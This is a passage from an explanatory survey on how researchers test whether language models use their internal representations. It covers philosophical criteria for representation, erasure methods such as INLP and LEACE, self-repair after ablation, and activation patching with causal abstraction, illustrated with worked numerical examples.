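A model misrepresents the part of speech of "waltzes" only if its activations generally carry information about part of speech and the downstream part of the model treats the activation for "waltzes" as indicating the wrong part of speech. A model whose activations carry no such information has no representation of part of speech that could be wrong.

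### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Harding's definition is about information. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams asks what it would mean for a model to use a structural correspondence, such as an internal map of cities. Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory also influenced Harding. In Shea's terms, a system has to exploit the correspondence, meaning that the correspondence helps explain how the system succeeds at a task.

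For example, each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other strongly. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain follows these links to find the shortest way to a goal. If so, the rat finds short routes because the links between cells match the layout of its surroundings.

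Some theories of representation depend on evolutionary history, which would make them hard to apply to software. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that Shea's does not, because learning can also give an internal state its function. The theory has critics even as an account of brains. Shea (2022) replies to John Krakauer, who objects to positing representations when they don't seem necessary to explain an animal's behaviour.

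Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. One of them, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal structure. In Shea's example of a case that fails this condition, neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone pairs a person's neurons with nearby objects so that differences in hue mirror some relation among the objects. However good the match, the hues would not represent that relation, because it is very unlikely that anything in the brain responds to them. A map of the world in a language model's activations would also fail the condition if it were at a token position that no later layer reads from.

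For a model to use a structural correspondence, the relation between its activations must affect its outputs. Erasing the activations for Oslo and Nairobi might ruin a model's answers about both cities without showing that anything in the model depends on the distance between those activations. Williams finds tentative evidence of such an effect in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They took a list of numbers that a model added to an activation when it gave "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland. When they added the same list in runs where the model would otherwise have named another country, the answer tended to move towards that country's capital, such as Beijing for China. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases and often only raised the capital's rank among the possible answers. Still, it suggests that the models respond to an offset shared by many pairs of countries and capitals.

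Philosophers disagree about whether a causal role of this general kind is enough to make something a representation. On what Artiga (2026) calls liberal views, even a detector can qualify. A detector is a mechanism that responds to very specific stimuli and has a particular effect downstream. Many philosophers want stricter criteria, partly because critics say liberal theories make representation trivial.

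A stricter condition, success relevance, requires the system's success to depend on how well the internal structure matches the thing outside. Williams imagines a frog in whose brain the distances between patterns of activity happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Suppose processing in the frog's brain also responds to the distances between those patterns. Altering them would then change what the frog does, so the structure meets the condition of causal sensitivity. But if the asteroids moved and the match was lost, the frog would catch just as many flies, so the match explains none of its success. A match between the same distances in its brain and something in its pond might explain some of it.

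We can adapt the coloured-neuron example to separate the conditions the other way round. Suppose the hues of a frog's neurons mirrored the positions of nearby flies, and did so most closely in the healthiest frogs. Frogs with a better match would catch more flies because they were healthier, and repainting their neurons would not change how many they caught. Similarly, as pretraining continues, a model's activations might come to match the map of the world more closely while the model also gets better at naming countries, even if no layer reads the map.

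These cases show success relevance without causal sensitivity if success relevance means only that success rises and falls with the match. But an explanation needs the match to produce the success, and if that is what success relevance means, these cases don't have it. On either reading, a correlation between a model's performance and the quality of its internal map is not enough to show that the model uses the map. The researcher has to change the match and see whether performance changes with it.

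Harding's ablation gives better evidence of causal sensitivity than of success relevance. If the output changes, the downstream part of the model must respond to something the ablation removed. If the output also gets worse in the expected way, the removed information was helping. But an ablation that removes latitude and temperature together can't show which one the structure has to match for the model to do well. Williams proposes varying how well the structure matches each one separately and comparing the effects on performance.

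### Disagreements about error and tasks

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps Harding's information criterion almost unchanged but departs from the rest. On this account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would survive small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. Yetman proposes these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

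Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion. Harding included it so that representation could explain a model's successes and misrepresentation its failures. Yetman replies with two examples about a map of Toronto. Someone who reads an accurate map with the compass pointing the wrong way will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only the highways will do perfectly well with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong. Explaining performance therefore requires an account of how the system uses the map, as well as whether the map is accurate.

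The examples count more against Harding's first version than against the revised one. In the first version, Harding held that when we explain a model's behaviour by its representations, misrepresentation is what explains its failure on an input. In the revised version, Harding calls misrepresentation one source of failure among others, and adds that an incorrect representation misleads the downstream part when used in the usual way, which typically makes the output worse. On that view, the traveller with the reversed compass has a correct map and uses it in an unusual way. The highway map easily meets the criterion, since it misrepresents most of the city.

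Leaving out misrepresentation also causes a practical problem. Suppose a model answers that New Orleans is in France. The activation might encode the latitude of Orléans, 48 degrees north, or it might encode the correct latitude, 30 degrees north, which a later layer then mishandles. Correcting the encoded latitude would fix the answer only in the first case. Someone who wants to fix the model needs to know which case applies, so Harding's test is worth running whether or not the definition includes the possibility of error.

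Leaving error out of the conditions for representation also creates a theoretical problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* holds that any theory has to explain how a state can have one definite content even though errors also cause it, a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If BERT's state for "verb" also occurs at "waltzes", we want to say that BERT has made a mistake, not that the state stands for "verb or waltzes". Yetman's account allows for inaccurate representations, but a list of conditions that doesn't mention error needs some other way to make this distinction.

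Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points. Likewise, if a model represents latitude, that should help explain its behaviour on every task where latitude matters. Harding's criteria support only the claim that the model represents latitude for the task the researcher tested.

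Yetman's wider claim explains more but takes more work to establish, because a researcher would have to test many tasks and conditions. It can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose removing latitude harms a model's answers about which of two cities is further north, but not its answers about which country a city is in. "The model represents latitude" could then be true on Yetman's account and still mislead anyone interested in how the model names countries. The narrower claim is more useful for explaining a particular output.

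Another dispute is about who decides what the task is. Harding stipulates it, arguing that tasks are easier to specify for artificial systems than for living ones because training optimises an explicit objective. She admits that models go through stages of training with different objectives, and that a researcher may want to explain a task that no one trained the model to do. Stipulating the task also lets her set aside the question of whether a model trained on text can represent the world independently of how people interpret it.

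However, the conclusion can depend on which success measure the researcher chooses. Suppose the model that gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are" after "the man with the children" gives 50% to each after an ablation removes information about grammatical number. A researcher tests it on essays by language learners, who sometimes write "are" because "children" is the nearest noun. Where an essay continues with "are", the ablation lowers the loss from 4.61 to 0.69. If more than about 15% of the essays do so, the ablation lowers the average loss. The model then predicts these essays better without the information, but does worse when scored by correct grammar. The intervention and the change in the probabilities are the same in both cases, but the researcher would conclude that the model uses grammatical number only when scoring it by correct grammar.

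Williams disagrees with Harding on this point and derives the task from the model's training, so that success is whatever training reinforced. This takes the choice away from the researcher and gives a reason to prefer one measure to another. But it requires knowing how the developer trained the model, which is often not public, and having a way to combine the several training objectives. It also makes it harder to ask about tasks that training never rewarded, which Harding's approach easily allows.

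Yetman prefers not to tie representation to success at all, because the misused map enables reliable failure. The asteroids are still no problem for this account, because the frog shows no behaviour related to them. But without the success measure, a researcher needs another way to decide which changes in a model's output are related to latitude, and the model's behaviour may not distinguish latitude from everything that correlates with it.

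Whichever definition they prefer, researchers need to establish whether later processing in the model responds to the structure, and whether the model does better at its task because the structure matches what it is supposed to represent. Erasing information, swapping activations between inputs and adding a direction mainly address the first question. Answering the second also requires a success measure that suits the model and a comparison with other things the structure might match.

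## Erasing a representation to see what the model loses

In an ablation, researchers delete something inside a model and measure how its output changes. For example, they might remove latitude from a model's activations and ask it which of two cities is further north. Its answers should get worse if it uses latitude to work this out, and change little if it doesn't.

Damage after an ablation doesn't prove that the model uses the erased representation, because the damage may come from something else the ablation did. The model may also use the representation and show no damage, because the rest of the model made up for the loss. The test's reliability depends heavily on how precisely the researcher can delete one property.

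### From whole components to single properties

The crudest method sets the output of a whole component, such as an attention head, to zero. But zero may be an abnormal value. If a neuron's value always lies between 8 and 12, the later layers have never processed a 0. Mean ablation instead sets the output to its average, perhaps 10 in this example, which is a normal value and carries no information about the particular input.

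Both methods delete everything a component contributes, and many tasks may rely on that contribution. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) located the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks, such as addition and science questions, in five models. Zeroing a task's own components usually hurt performance more than zeroing a random set of the same size. But zeroing another task's components hurt almost as much as zeroing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one method of locating components and 5.4 under another. A drop in performance can therefore show that a component matters without showing that it does anything specific to the task.

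To remove one property and keep the rest, a researcher can delete a direction. In the earlier example of Oslo and Nairobi, latitude increased along the arrow (0.6, 0.8) by about 12 degrees per unit. Suppose New Orleans is at (5.5, −1), which is 2.5 units along the arrow, or 30 degrees north. Projecting out the direction means subtracting each city's distance along the arrow, times the arrow:

- Oslo: (3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0)
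- New Orleans: (5.5, −1) − 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)
- Nairobi: (4, −3) − 0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

All three cities are now at zero along the arrow, so the old probe predicts the same latitude for each. But Oslo is still in a different place from the other two, and a new probe could learn that cities near (0, 0) are far north.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repeating the projection. The researcher trains a probe, projects out the directions it uses, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common category. In the example, the second round would project out the direction from (0, 0) to (4, −3), and all three cities would end up at (0, 0). This would erase latitude along with everything else that distinguished the cities.

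Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one step. The 2023 paper *LEACE* proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every category. The "if" half has a short proof. For any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be with each activation replaced by its category's average. If those averages are all equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time, so it couldn't beat a constant guess.

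Many linear maps make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, in average squared distance:

erased activation = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula therefore subtracts the part of the activation that is linearly related to the property. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting a single direction is a special case of LEACE that applies when the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

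For a numerical property such as latitude, LEACE guarantees that a linear regression can't beat guessing the average. In the example, it moves Oslo and Nairobi to the point halfway between them, (3.5, 0.5), and leaves New Orleans at (5.5, −1). Oslo and Nairobi have an average latitude of 30 degrees, the same as New Orleans, so the best linear prediction is 30 degrees everywhere. Unlike INLP, LEACE keeps New Orleans distinguishable from the other two cities.

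The guarantee covers only linear predictors, but a model's later layers are nonlinear. It also applies to the inputs as a whole, so a probe trained only on European cities might still succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when both groups have the same average. Suppose that after erasure every southern city scores 0, three quarters of northern cities score 1, and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a random northern city scores higher than a random southern one 75% of the time.

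### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) established this approach in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove six linguistic properties, one at a time, from the final activations of BERT, which predicts a word from the context on both sides. They then measured how often BERT's top prediction was still the correct word. In the first version of the experiment, BERT could see the word in its input, so it normally got 94% right.

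They used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, to see how much damage removing any directions in that quantity would do. The other gave BERT the correct label for the missing property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
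|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence that BERT uses the 12 part-of-speech tags is strong. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random directions, and restoring them raised accuracy to 97.3%. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

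Elazar and colleagues also ran a version that hid the word from BERT, as is done in its training. Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate", from "of" to "say", or from "a" to "final". The larger drop for conjunctions is roughly what we'd expect if BERT uses part of speech, because knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction narrows it to a few candidates, while knowing it is a noun still leaves thousands.

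Probe accuracy did not predict the damage from removing a property; the rank correlation across the six properties was close to zero (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so this result does not rule out a moderate one. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions.

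That result applies only to the last step, in which BERT turns its final activation into a word. When the researchers hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, accuracy fell. BERT may use phrase boundaries in those layers and only retain the information in later ones. Wang and colleagues also found that probes could still read part of speech late in pretraining, after the loss had become less sensitive to the probes' directions.

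### How cleanly the methods remove a property

INLP removes a lot of information besides its target. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT's activations, and a probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, after which linear probes could do no better than guessing. The two methods also gave different results about where BERT uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Much of the damage INLP did at layer 6 probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

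Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model in turn. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the next-token loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

Even LEACE may exaggerate how much some models rely on part of speech. In Pythia 12B, erasing part of speech raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor based only on how common each token is. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use other information in the context, so some of this damage probably came from later layers mishandling unfamiliar activations.

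Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well several methods do what they are supposed to do. An intervention's completeness is how fully it removes or changes its target property, and its selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks.) They estimated both with fresh probes that had played no part in the intervention. For removing a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the formula is

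completeness = 1 − 2 × |P(plural) − 0.5|

Completeness is 1 if the fresh probe gives each value a probability of 50%, and 0 if it gives either value 100%. Selectivity is 1 if the probes for other properties give the same probabilities as before. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either is low.

They tested the methods on sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the nearest noun, "keys". These are the scores in the final layer for four of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting:

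| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes linear probes' directions repeatedly | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes a small set of directions found by optimisation | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | uses INLP's probes to switch the property's value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the value according to a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

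A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the fresh probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83%. By this measure, INLP left most of the information about its target in place. In nearly every layer, both removal methods were less reliable than the methods that switch the value. No method was reliable in all layers. The study covered only one model and two properties, and did not include LEACE.

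The low scores may partly reflect the probes. Canby and colleagues point out that replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence with the opposite grammatical number, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The fresh probes were therefore never trained on anything like an erased activation, so their predictions for one may not mean much. The researchers conclude that the problem is with erasure itself, not with any particular method. BERT's own later layers were not trained on such activations either.

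### Damage without use

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation can produce activations that no input would, and that models may respond to them erratically. One cause is the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters a layer or the unembedding matrix. Deleting a component's output usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Zeroing the output of one head in Pythia-160M always enlarged the rest of the stream in this way on the tokens where that head helped most. Zeroing another head's output sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

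An ablation can also do much more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They place any replacement value for such a neuron on a scale:

dose = 2 × (midpoint − new value) / (value for opposite statement − original value)

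The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and the dose multiplies the neuron's distance from that midpoint. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron is at 6 for a true statement and 4 for the false one. Setting it to 5 is a dose of 0, as intended. For the true statement, setting it to 0 is a dose of −5, which pushes the model towards "false" far more strongly than the false statement would. The model might then answer wrongly because of the push rather than because it lacks information.

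Mean ablation can have the same problem. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 5.5 and its values for another pair are 5.1 and 4.9, replacing its value with the average gives the true statement a dose of +5, which greatly strengthens the signal the experiment was meant to remove.

Removing the same number of random directions is a helpful control, but it may change an activation much less than removing the probe's directions, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, uses controls that match the size and position of the ablation's change and differ only in being unrelated to what the deleted block computed. If such a control does as much damage as the ablation, the ablation's damage is not evidence that the model uses the deleted information.

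Matching the size doesn't help with correlated properties. If average temperature fell by a fixed amount for every degree of latitude, erasing latitude with LEACE would also stop a linear probe from reading temperature. Harding's advice to use inputs where two such properties don't follow their usual correlation would help here. Quito, for example, is almost on the equator but cool, because it is high in the Andes. If the ablation hurts the model's answers about Quito's temperature as much as its answers about Quito's latitude, it has removed more than latitude.

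### Use without damage

The opposite error occurs when a model has a second copy of the information. Suppose two attention heads each signal that the subject is singular, and a later layer raises the logit of "is" by 4 if it receives the signal from either head.

| Heads deleted | Change in the logit of "is" |
|---|---|
| first only | 0 |
| second only | 0 |
| both | −4 |

If two attention heads carry the same signal for choosing a verb, a researcher who deletes one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the model depends on that signal. The second copy can be even harder to find if it is a backup that becomes active only when the first is missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and the same lack of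 effect when deleted. They therefore delete the first component, then measure how much more the output changes when they also delete others.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, with prompts like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found three heads that copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output, and eight backup heads. The correct name's logit was originally 2.57 higher than the other name's, and deleting the three main heads reduced this lead by only 0.28. Deleting the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

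Gong and colleagues then ranked the other heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were deleted. The ranking separated the eight backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead deleted other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40. The backups therefore seem to respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general.

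Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it has also been found in a larger model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, deleted attention layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate from dropout.

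Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. The rescaling step alone made up for very roughly 30% of a head's contribution, so part of self-repair is a side effect of the ablation and doesn't involve a second copy.

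Another part of the self-repair comes from components that counteract the deleted one. In GPT-2 small, some heads lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. When the main name-copying heads are deleted, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to two of them.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair works like this more generally. They changed the dose of the main true-or-false neurons gradually and measured what later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer. Within the normal range of doses, the contribution was close to a straight line:

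contribution = baseline + slope × dose

For example, a neuron with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 at a dose of +1 in the intact model, which works against the correct answer. When an ablation reduces the dose to 0, its contribution becomes +1. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change can look like compensation for the ablation. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at other doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

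On the name task, seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small behaved the same way, so some of the "backups" may be heads that normally lower the correct answer's score and do so less after the main component is deleted. The distinction matters for deciding whether the model has a second copy of the information, but in either case the deletion understates what the main component contributes. The results for larger models come from a single task with one-word answers, so we don't know how far the rule extends.

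Later layers can also recover a property erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers could still recover it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from other words. A small effect from erasing a property at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Erasing it at every layer, as *LEACE* does, is a stricter test.

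For components, a researcher can delete all the ones that seem to matter and then search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. It deleted the connections that a first search had found, and a second search with the same method then found almost no others that could make this distinction. This makes a compact backup unlikely, but the models could still have one that is spread over many more connections or that works only on other kinds of text.

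## Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed for another input. Ablation, by contrast, can leave a model with an activation that no real text would produce. Patching can also be a more precise test, because a researcher can predict which new answer the model will give, not only that its answer will get worse.

### How activation patching works

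Suppose we want to know where a model looks up which city a landmark is in. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but put the saved activation in the same place.
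3. Compare the output with the outputs of two ordinary runs.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the activation probably carries information about the city, and later layers respond to it. A common score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers often call the run that supplies the activation the clean run and the other one the corrupted run, and calculate how much of the gap between them the swap closes:

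recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 75%. Before the swap, the model gives "Rome" about 7 times the probability of "Paris", and afterwards it gives "Paris" about 12 times the probability of "Rome".

The swap transfers everything that differs between the two activations. Paris and Rome differ in country, language and latitude, so a recovery of 75% doesn't show which of these the later layers respond to. Ideally, the two inputs differ in only one respect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested whether extra differences matter in CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating information inside language models. Its prompts for subject–verb agreement change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to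 "senators". Changing the noun but keeping its number had no effect on the choice of verb on average, so the extra difference had little effect on the results in this case.

A researcher can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two experiments can disagree. Suppose two attention heads each signal that the answer is "Paris":

| What a later layer needs | One clean head copied into the corrupted run | One corrupted head copied into the clean run |
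|---|---|---|
| a signal from either head | recovers 100% | loses 0% |
| a signal from both heads | recovers 0% | loses 100% |

Copying an activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to change the answer, and copying one into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that researchers often describe a successful swap as finding "the" mechanism for a behaviour. But a successful swap into the corrupted run shows only that the component is sufficient, and another component might have worked just as well.

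### Total, indirect and direct effects

Recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, two quantities from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the output when the whole input changes, which in the example is 4 − (−2) = 6. The indirect effect through an activation is the change in the output when the input stays the same and only that activation takes its value from the other input. In the example, patching gives an indirect effect of 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5.

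The direct effect is the change in the logit difference when the input changes but the activation keeps its old value. To measure it, a researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt with the activation from the Colosseum prompt. If the logit difference is then −0.5, the direct effect is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The effect is "direct" only in the sense that it bypasses the chosen activation, and it may still pass through many other heads and layers.

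In this case the indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect, but they don't have to. If either of two heads is enough on its own, the indirect effect through one head and the direct effect that bypasses it are both 6. If the later layer needs both heads, each effect is zero. A small indirect effect therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the effect takes another route.

Some swaps can't show where the model keeps the information. If both prompts have the same number of tokens and a researcher copies the activations at every position of one layer, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run, so the recovery is always 100%. Swapping only part of a layer can recover more than 100%, because a run that mixes parts of two inputs can move the output further than either input would alone. When Tanyel and Ayvaz copied activations at an adjective and a verb in film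 reviews run through Pythia-410m, the recovery was about 120% in two middle layers.

### Averages and single prompts

Researchers usually average the effect of a swap over many prompts, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, and a swap raises this to 60. The swap may have added 40 refusals and kept the original 20. The average effect would be the same if the swap had caused 60 new refusals and made the model comply with the 20 requests it used to refuse.

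Joshi and colleagues describe this difference with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them. A probe tests whether an activation correlates with refusal. Averaging over patched runs tests whether changing the activation changes the refusal rate. That average doesn't establish that a particular change would have stopped a particular jailbreak, which is a counterfactual claim and belongs on the highest rung.

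A researcher can test the simplest counterfactual claims by rerunning the model on the same jailbreak with a different activation and checking whether it refuses. For these claims, the view that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable without additional controlled data seems too pessimistic. It is much harder to establish that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because the researcher has to decide which activations that recognition would have changed. A result for one prompt may also not hold for another.

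In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the method supports. The researchers judged the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the result is about wording and doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

### Testing a whole algorithm

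High recovery shows that an activation matters, but not what the model computes with it. Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about the whole computation. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Suppose a model can add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. We need a base input, such as 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, such as 4 + 5 + 6. In the algorithm, the sum of the first two numbers is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base but replaces that sum with its value from the source, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

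The researcher then copies the activation that supposedly holds the partial sum from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, it matches the algorithm's prediction. That result is better evidence than a change from 6, the base's answer, to 15, the source's answer, because an activation that already held the finished answer would also produce 15.

However, this pair of inputs can't show which two numbers the model adds first. If the model starts with the last two numbers, the source supplies 5 + 6 = 11 and the base supplies 1, which also makes 12. The ambiguity arises because each number in the source is exactly 3 more than the matching number in the base. The source 4 + 6 + 8 would separate the hypotheses:

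| Numbers the model adds first | Prediction with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Prediction with source 4 + 6 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| first and second | 12 | 13 |
| first and third | 12 | 14 |
| second and third | 12 | 15 |

Researchers repeat the test on many input pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) treats a score of 100% as showing that the algorithm faithfully explains the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. Other algorithms might still score as well, especially if the researcher hasn't chosen inputs that distinguish them.

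Accuracy and logit difference can give very different impressions of the same swap, so it is best to report both. Wu and colleagues imagine an intervention that lowers the probability of the original answer from 50.5% to 50.25%. This halves the logit difference but leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the accuracy is zero. Makelov and colleagues argue, in response to this kind of worry, that several components often contribute to one answer, so a swap that reliably moves the logit difference halfway may be important even if it never changes the answer alone.

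### Learning which part of an activation to swap

Because one activation carries many properties, researchers often want to swap only one direction within it. If v is an arrow of length 1, the formula is

patched activation = base + (source's distance along v − base's distance along v) × v

In the earlier two-number example, latitude increased along the arrow (0.6, 0.8). Nairobi, at (4, −3), was 0 units along the arrow, and Oslo, at (3, 4), was 5 units along it. Copying Oslo's latitude into Nairobi's activation gives (4, −3) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 1). A probe would now give a latitude of 60 degrees north, while the part of the activation at right angles to the arrow would not change.

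If the model uses this direction only for latitude, it should now put the city at 60 degrees north but still in Kenya. *RAVEL* scores methods on whether they change the intended attribute and whether they leave the others unchanged. Swapping the whole activation scores badly because it changes the country too.

Distributed alignment search learns which direction to swap. It starts with a random direction and performs the swap on many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the hypothesized algorithm determines what the network should output after the swap, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that output and the network's actual output. Gradient descent adjusts the direction and leaves the network's weights fixed. To find a subspace with several dimensions, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates.

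This method is much more likely than a probe to find a direction that later layers respond to, because it is trained to change an output rather than to predict a property. But since the training optimizes for a large effect, a large effect alone doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Researchers also need to check whether training just produced a direction that forces the answer.

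### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They give an example of a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)
output = 2 × second number + third number

The third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

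Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source. Swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This swap uses the difference between the inputs' first numbers to make the second number nonzero, which produces the same output as swapping the third.

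They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, with prompts like the earlier ones about Mary and John. The order of the two names varied, and the swap was supposed to make the model confuse the person giving the object with the person receiving it. These are the effects in the model's ninth layer:

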